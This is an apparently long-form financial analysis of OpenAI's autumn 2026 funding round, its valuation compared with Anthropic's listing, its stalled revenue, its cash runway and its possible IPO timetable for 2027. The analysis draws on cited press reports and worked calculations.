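People familiar with the September plan described it as a bridge that would give OpenAI capital in place of an IPO, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). Altman told Bloomberg TV on 29 September that OpenAI wanted to make some of its coming safety decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company", and that he expected investors to be patient. That same week, while seeking a valuation 64% above March's, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet its internal safety standards.

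Some investors objected to the $1.4 trillion valuation, and on 22 October reports appeared that OpenAI had cut it to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm. OpenAI was also negotiating for computing capacity from the UAE. It wanted signatures by around 30 October.

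The deadline passed before the round was filled. On 2 November, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion, according to *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026). A Bloomberg report summarized in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026) said that about $11 billion had reached OpenAI's account by 6 November, and that people familiar with the round expected more within weeks, for a total of up to $20 billion.

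Coatue and the fund manager T. Rowe Price contributed to that first payment. The wider round also included SoftBank, the venture capital firms Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, and the UAE group. The summary does not list the UAE group among those who had already paid, so some of the missing money may just have been late. OpenAI was also working with banks to raise money from individuals, as it had in March.

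Friar told CNBC the same day that the round was still open and that its valuation was almost one and a half times March's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). Her comparison holds up:

$1.25 trillion ÷ $852 billion = 1.47

This compares the valuation before the new money with the March valuation after that round's money, which is the right way to measure earlier investors' gains. Someone who bought in March was up 47% on paper seven months later, even though the new round fell short of what OpenAI had asked for.

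Reports of the total differ a little. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a post on X that attributed the $15 billion figure to CNBC. According to Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026), the Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion at the start of December and reported that OpenAI had extended the round. The $15 billion may have included money promised but not yet paid. If so, either about $4 billion was still unpaid three weeks later or some investors had backed out.

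### A price to compare, and another place to invest

A private company and its investors usually have little evidence to use when they negotiate a price. Before November, OpenAI and its investors could refer to the last private rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic, leaked revenue figures, and listed technology companies in other businesses. Anthropic's listing gave them audited accounts and a share price that changed every day.

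The simplest comparison divides a company's valuation by its annualized third-quarter revenue, which was $67.8 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI was asking for about 31 times its revenue. The table shows what OpenAI would have been worth at Anthropic's multiple on four dates:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's valuation | Multiple of revenue | OpenAI at that multiple |
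|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November (IPO price) | $83 | $1.49 trillion | 22 | $880 billion |
| 24 November | about $82 | $1.47 trillion | 22 | $870 billion |
| 1 December | $110 | $1.97 trillion | 29 | $1.16 trillion |
| 4 December | about $120 | $2.16 trillion | 32 | $1.27 trillion |

In the week of the IPO, this comparison implied that OpenAI was worth barely more than its March valuation and was overpriced by more than 40%. Counting Anthropic's partner sales net, as OpenAI does, raises the implied value to about $955 billion, still far below $1.25 trillion.

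An investor would therefore have wanted a reason to pay more for OpenAI's revenue than for Anthropic's, and there was no obvious one in the third-quarter results. Both companies' revenue grew by about 50%. OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes, which cautioned that the two keep their accounts differently. Anthropic also received 55% of what businesses spent on using language models in their own software, nearly twice OpenAI's share. OpenAI's best counterargument was its lead among consumers, which could be worth more once advertising in ChatGPT grows.

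By 4 December the same comparison supported OpenAI's price. Neither company had published new results in the meantime, so the change came entirely from Anthropic's share price. An investor deciding whether to sign can wait for a week when Anthropic's shares fall, which makes OpenAI's price look high. Private shares should also normally cost less than listed ones, because the owner can't easily sell them. An illustrative 20% discount for that would lower the December figure to about $1 trillion.

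Because private shares are hard to sell, a listed rival also competes with OpenAI for investors' money. A fund that bought Anthropic's shares on the market could sell them the next day, while one that bought OpenAI's shares in November 2026 probably could not sell them on an exchange until a lock-up ended. If OpenAI listed in June 2027, that would be in December 2027. The difference matters most to mutual funds, since US rules stop them from buying more hard-to-sell investments once these make up 15% of their assets. Until November, anyone who wanted to invest in a large AI developer with no other business had to accept limits on selling. Individuals, whom OpenAI was trying to reach through banks, could now buy Anthropic's shares through an ordinary brokerage account.

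Nvidia and Microsoft, both OpenAI backers, bought shares through the private sale in Anthropic's offering. Neither appears in the reports on OpenAI's autumn round. Both sell computing power or chips to Anthropic, so they had business reasons to invest in it, and their purchases don't prove that they had become less interested in OpenAI.

### How much the order mattered

Anthropic's successful listing cannot explain why OpenAI's round fell short, because OpenAI had cut its price by 22 October, four days before Anthropic published its accounts and four weeks before its shares traded. The $11 billion had also arrived before the IPO. Investors already had leaked figures for Anthropic's revenue and knew that a listing was coming, so they may have compared the two companies early, but they could not yet have seen the market's price for Anthropic.

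The general fall in technology stocks explains the price cut better. A 13% fall would have taken OpenAI's $1.4 trillion target to about $1.22 trillion, close to its eventual price, although part of the fall in stocks came after 22 October. Bloomberg's report also linked OpenAI's smaller plan to the sell-off in AI shares. OpenAI's target fell 11%, while Anthropic's valuation at its IPO was 25% below what had been expected in the summer. This made OpenAI more expensive relative to Anthropic, which may be one reason the lower price still did not fill the round.

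Another likely cause is the mistaken run rate of nearly $70 billion, which made OpenAI's original price of $1.4 trillion look like 20 times revenue. With the run rate corrected to about $50 billion, that price was 28 times revenue, and two weeks later OpenAI's price was lower. However, investors who had seen OpenAI's own numbers would not have needed the correction.

The order of listing is a more plausible cause of the shortfall after 6 November. OpenAI expected up to $9 billion more within weeks, and by the Financial Times' count almost none of it had come by 1 December. During those weeks Anthropic held its roadshow, listed, and briefly traded at a price that made OpenAI look expensive. But California also sued OpenAI in that period, and OpenAI's run rate had stopped growing. Either could have made investors hesitate, and nobody has published investors' reasons for holding back.

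Investors probably had the money but did not want OpenAI's shares on those terms. Orders for seven times the original 825 million shares would have come to about $450 billion at the top of Anthropic's price range. Investors inflate such orders because they expect to receive only part of what they ask for, but even a small fraction of the unfilled orders would have covered OpenAI's $9 billion shortfall. A clearer test will come if Anthropic's shares stay near $120. If OpenAI's round then fills at $1.25 trillion, price was the main obstacle. If it stays half full, investors are worried about OpenAI itself or about how long they would have to wait to sell.

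Friar was too relaxed about the order if her remark covered private fundraising, but no private round was in the news in August, and she was talking about the IPO. The early evidence on the IPO mostly supports her. Anthropic showed that public investors would put a record sum into an AI developer with an operating loss and enormous compute commitments, even in a falling market and only months after SpaceX's shares had disappointed many buyers. Going first also cost Anthropic money. At $120 a share, the investors in its IPO had a paper gain of about $42 billion, part of which Anthropic could have kept by charging more. OpenAI's bankers can use that gain to argue for a higher price, which is the benefit Buyer had in mind.

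The shortfall affects the date of OpenAI's listing more directly, because the new money could have let the company wait another quarter or two. At the cash burn projected for 2027, it would last this long:

$30 billion ÷ $63 billion × 12 = 5.7 months

$11 billion ÷ $63 billion × 12 = 2.1 months

The part of the round that OpenAI received pays for about two months of delay, while the full amount would have paid for nearly six, so OpenAI is less able to postpone the listing beyond 2027.

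## December 2026: stalled revenue, the cash position and the steps left before a listing

On 3 December 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, and one source put it about 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast for the quarter. Neither individuals nor businesses had raised their spending as much as the company expected, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the report. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

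Rounding could hide growth of a few percent in the run rate, since Mills put it at $50 billion on 8 October while others had it approaching that level. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI calculates the figure by adding what it earns from active subscriptions to a yearly projection based on customers' recent usage. If "recent" meant the last week of November, Thanksgiving could have lowered the projection, because American offices do less work then. But neither effect could hide growth at the summer's pace, which would have taken the run rate to about $71 billion by the end of November.

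The reported shortfall implies a target:

$50 billion ÷ 0.8 = $62.5 billion

If this was the target for the end of November, OpenAI had planned to grow about 12% a month, and another month of that growth would have brought its run rate to $70 billion. Bloomberg reported in October that OpenAI had told investors to expect that run rate by the end of the year, so the Journal's figure is believable.

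GPT-6.2 probably explains only part of the stall in revenue. Forlini reported that one early tester "genuinely hated" some aspects of the model and did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but praised its ability to operate a computer. Google's new Neon model was also taking market share. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, so it may have had no new top model to sell for part of the two months. Some of the price-conscious customers it had won from Claude Code may also have left.

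In the statements that news outlets quoted, OpenAI did not dispute the figures. It said it was still in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential, and pointed to advertising, cybersecurity and the doubling of its enterprise run rate in the third quarter. That doubling happened before the stall, so it isn't evidence against the report. Advertising had reached a run rate of $3 billion, according to 박, so doubling it would raise the total run rate by only 6%.

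The stall hardly affects OpenAI's revenue for 2026. The company recently told investors to expect $35 billion for the year, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. Even with a flat run rate in the fourth quarter, it would almost get there:

$5.7 billion + $6.7 billion + $10 billion + $12.5 billion = $34.9 billion

The 2027 forecast of about $105 billion is much harder to meet. If OpenAI starts the year with a run rate of $50 billion, it would have to grow about 11% every month to reach that total, ending the year with a run rate of about $175 billion. It grew by more than 11% a month in the summer of 2026, but only for three months.

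### The fall in AI shares

Shares fell first in Asia. SoftBank's shares dropped sharply on Friday after the Journal's report, and the South Korean market, which is sensitive to AI news, also fell, according to trend.at's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* (2026). In New York, the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.37% and the technology companies in the S&P 500 lost more than 3.8%. Oracle's shares reached their lowest price in more than three years, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%.

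The sell-off had other causes besides OpenAI. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% after the news site Semafor reported that the chipmaker would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report. The day before, senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the suspected diversion of its chips. The US had also lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected it to gain 85,000. Press reports on the day's trading disagreed about the main cause: Xinhua published *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), while The Straits Times published *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

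SoftBank's fall is better evidence of OpenAI's effect than the Nasdaq's, because Tokyo trading closed before the US jobs figures came out. Anthropic sells much the same products and its shares were roughly flat on Friday, so investors were probably less worried about demand for AI than about whether OpenAI could pay suppliers such as Oracle.

Nvidia's fall is also relevant to Friar's reported worry about readiness. Nvidia is highly profitable and has been listed for decades, yet it lost almost 8% of its value in a day, partly because of news of one late report. A newly listed OpenAI with heavy losses would probably fall further if it filed late.

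### Brockman's memo

Brockman sent staff the memo about "time-discounted revenue" on the same Thursday. According to Constantin, he wrote, "We're going to become a public company," and said this would bring more scrutiny of OpenAI's business figures. He wanted staff to welcome the pressures that make a business more disciplined and resist those that get in the way of the mission, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026).

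Time-discounted revenue is the present value of the revenue OpenAI expects to earn in the future. The press reports don't give the discount rate. With an illustrative rate of 20% a year, $100 million would count as:

$100 million ÷ 1.2^0.5 = $91 million, if it arrives in six months

$100 million ÷ 1.2^2 = $69 million, if it arrives in two years

A two-year project would therefore have to earn about 31% more than a six-month one to look equally good. Brockman told staff that most projects should aim for about six months because "two years is an eternity in AI". He made exceptions for long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs, and for keeping OpenAI's general reasoning models at the frontier. OpenAI expects its revenue to depend most on those models for the next two years.

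The new measure replaces the number of weekly users, which Brockman called a proxy, since it takes another step to turn users into revenue. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million pay for a subscription. Even if all its advertising revenue came from the other 1.1 billion, it would earn only about $2.70 a year from each.

But the measure counts revenue, not profit, so a project that brings in $100 million counts the same whether it costs $50 million or $150 million. Brockman argued, correctly, that using computing power more efficiently frees some of it for work that earns money, but this only partly makes up for leaving out costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter.

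In August Friar had told staff that OpenAI could list before 2027 if the business "continues to inflect", but by December revenue had stalled. This doesn't contradict her promise of 2027, because her condition applied only to an earlier listing, which Altman had already ruled out. Friar had described growth as something OpenAI already had and that could bring the listing forward, while Brockman was now asking staff to produce growth because the listing was coming.

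The stall may affect the price more than the date. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood around AI improves quickly (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said the two "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". The $1.25 trillion OpenAI was asking for is 17% less than Anthropic's valuation at its IPO. If Altman still refuses to list below a certain price, as he reportedly did in June, a lower price could also delay the listing.

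### How long the cash lasts

Friar also told staff in August that the March round gave OpenAI flexibility. The company had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 박. It expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had first forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). If it kept burning cash at that rate:

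$130 billion ÷ $45 billion a year = 2.9 years

The money would then last until August 2029. However, OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it must have burned cash much faster than that in the rest of the year:

($45 billion − $3.7 billion) ÷ 3 = $13.8 billion a quarter, or about $55 billion a year

The third-quarter operating loss works out to $54 billion a year, almost the same as the annual cash burn. The two measures differ because the operating loss includes stock pay, which uses no cash, and leaves out most of what a company spends on equipment in the quarter. Yang names computing contracts and hardware as the main reasons for the burn. The hardware includes OpenAI's own AI chip, code-named Jalapeno, and a consumer device.

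OpenAI forecasts that it will burn $40 billion in 2027. The total for 2026 and 2027 is $85 billion, close to the $90 billion projected in Rolfes's July note, but more than half of it now falls in 2026. The lower figure for 2027 depends on revenue tripling. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and OpenAI cut no costs, the missing $55 billion would raise the burn to $95 billion. This is an extreme case, since lower sales would require less computing power, but OpenAI reportedly has to pay Oracle the same amount however much it sells.

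The best source for later years is a July presentation described by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, $27 billion less than it had projected in May. Subtracting the latest forecasts for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. This estimate is rough because it combines forecasts from July and December.

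The table starts with $130 billion at the end of September 2026. Except in the first row, it assumes that OpenAI burns about $13.8 billion in the fourth quarter.

| Cash burn | Cash runs out |
|---|---|
| $45 billion a year | August 2029 |
| $40 billion in 2027, then $64 billion a year | March 2029 |
| $55 billion a year | February 2029 |
| $63 billion in 2027, then $85 billion a year (July note) | August 2028 |
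| $95 billion a year from 2027 (no revenue growth) | March 2028 |

The $11 billion from November's private round would add three months at most.

Friar's claim holds up in that OpenAI could get through 2027 without an IPO in all five cases. But a company can't safely wait until its cash runs out to raise more. If OpenAI wants to keep 12 months of cash on hand, every date in the table comes a year earlier, and in the two worst cases it would need new money in August or March 2027. Its flexibility therefore depends on revenue growth, which had just stalled.

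The compute commitments make that dependence stronger. They come to about $750 billion by 2030, nearly six times OpenAI's cash. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026, they would cost $150 billion a year. But OpenAI's forecasts for 2027 leave room for less than that, even if it spent money on nothing else:

$105 billion of revenue + $40 billion of cash burn = $145 billion

Most of the payments must therefore come later, unless partners cover part of them. According to Stan, partners pay for some of the building, which is how OpenAI could lower its projected cash burn while raising its planned spending on computing power and infrastructure to $856 billion. The July presentation also forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grows at a steady rate from $105 billion in 2027 to reach that forecast, the total for the five years will be about $880 billion, only slightly more than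 the planned spending. A cash reserve of $130 billion could cover a bad year, but not a lasting stall in revenue.

OpenAI could borrow instead of listing, and it plans to borrow either way. But Dina notes that it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes loans expensive. At 9%, the rate on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom, interest on the $40 billion needed to cover OpenAI's 2027 cash burn would be $3.6 billion a year. More private money also looks hard to raise. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that not one wealthy client had shown interest in the current round (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). This is also a bad sign for Friar's plan to reserve part of the IPO for individuals.

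### A timetable for 2027

The SEC's rules on the age of accounts divide 2027 into several periods in which OpenAI could list. Besides the 135-day limit that applied to Anthropic, the SEC also has a rule for the start of the year. A company that is not yet listed can use its September accounts until 14 February, 45 days after the year ends. After that, it needs audited accounts for the whole of 2026.

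Anthropic's listing gives a realistic pace for the other steps. It took 23 days from the public S-1 to the final price, with trading starting the day after. The required wait used up 15 of those days, so the roadshow lasted about eight days at most. At the same pace, OpenAI's deadlines would be:

| Latest accounts in the S-1 | Last day to publish the S-1 | Last day for the SEC to clear the sale |
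|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 14 February 2027 |
| 31 December 2026, audited | 21 April 2027 | 14 May 2027 |
| 31 March 2027 | 20 July 2027 | 12 August 2027 |
| 30 June 2027 | 19 October 2027 | 11 November 2027 |

A deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next working day. OpenAI can also publish an S-1 earlier and add newer accounts before the sale, as Anthropic did.

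A listing by mid-February would be very fast, but OpenAI would not have to wait for the 2026 audit. The latest quarter in its accounts would be the third, when revenue grew by almost 50%. OpenAI would still have to disclose the later stall in revenue if it was serious.

The next opening depends on when the auditors finish OpenAI's 2026 accounts. They have already audited the 2025 accounts. Zitron (2026), who saw the audited documents, reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company lost about $38.5 billion that year. The largest listed companies have to file their annual accounts within 60 days of the year's end, or by about 1 March, while a newly listed company such as Anthropic has until 31 March. If OpenAI finished its 2026 accounts between those dates and published its S-1 immediately, it could start trading between late March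 and late April. Questions from the SEC's staff about the new accounts could add a few weeks but would still leave time before 14 May.

OpenAI may prefer to wait until it can add first-quarter accounts, probably in the first half of May, and list in late May or June. The 2026 accounts will end with the quarter in which growth stalled, so the first-quarter accounts would be the first to show any recovery early in 2027. Without a recovery, OpenAI would have a reason to list before those accounts are due, or to wait until the second half of the year for better ones.

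The SEC may still change some of its rules in 2027. If it shortens the wait before the roadshow, OpenAI could publish its filing later than the table shows. Until any change takes effect, OpenAI has to plan around the dates above.

The timetable is compatible with the latest reported date. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported at the start of December that OpenAI had moved its listing to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the same date, but the two articles describe the same fundraising details and probably share a source. The new date is a delay from the autumn listing OpenAI had once planned, but it falls in the earlier half of the year Friar gave staff in August. The accounting rules comfortably allow a listing by then, so the harder questions are whether OpenAI's reporting is ready and what investors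 will pay.

The first official sign that a date is near will be the public S-1. The press may report meetings with large investors before that, but OpenAI can hold them and still wait. A public S-1 doesn't commit the company to sell shares either. A published price range will be a stronger sign, and it usually comes at the start of the roadshow, a week or two before trading. To list by 30 June at Anthropic's pace, OpenAI would have to publish its S-1 by Friday 4 June 2027.
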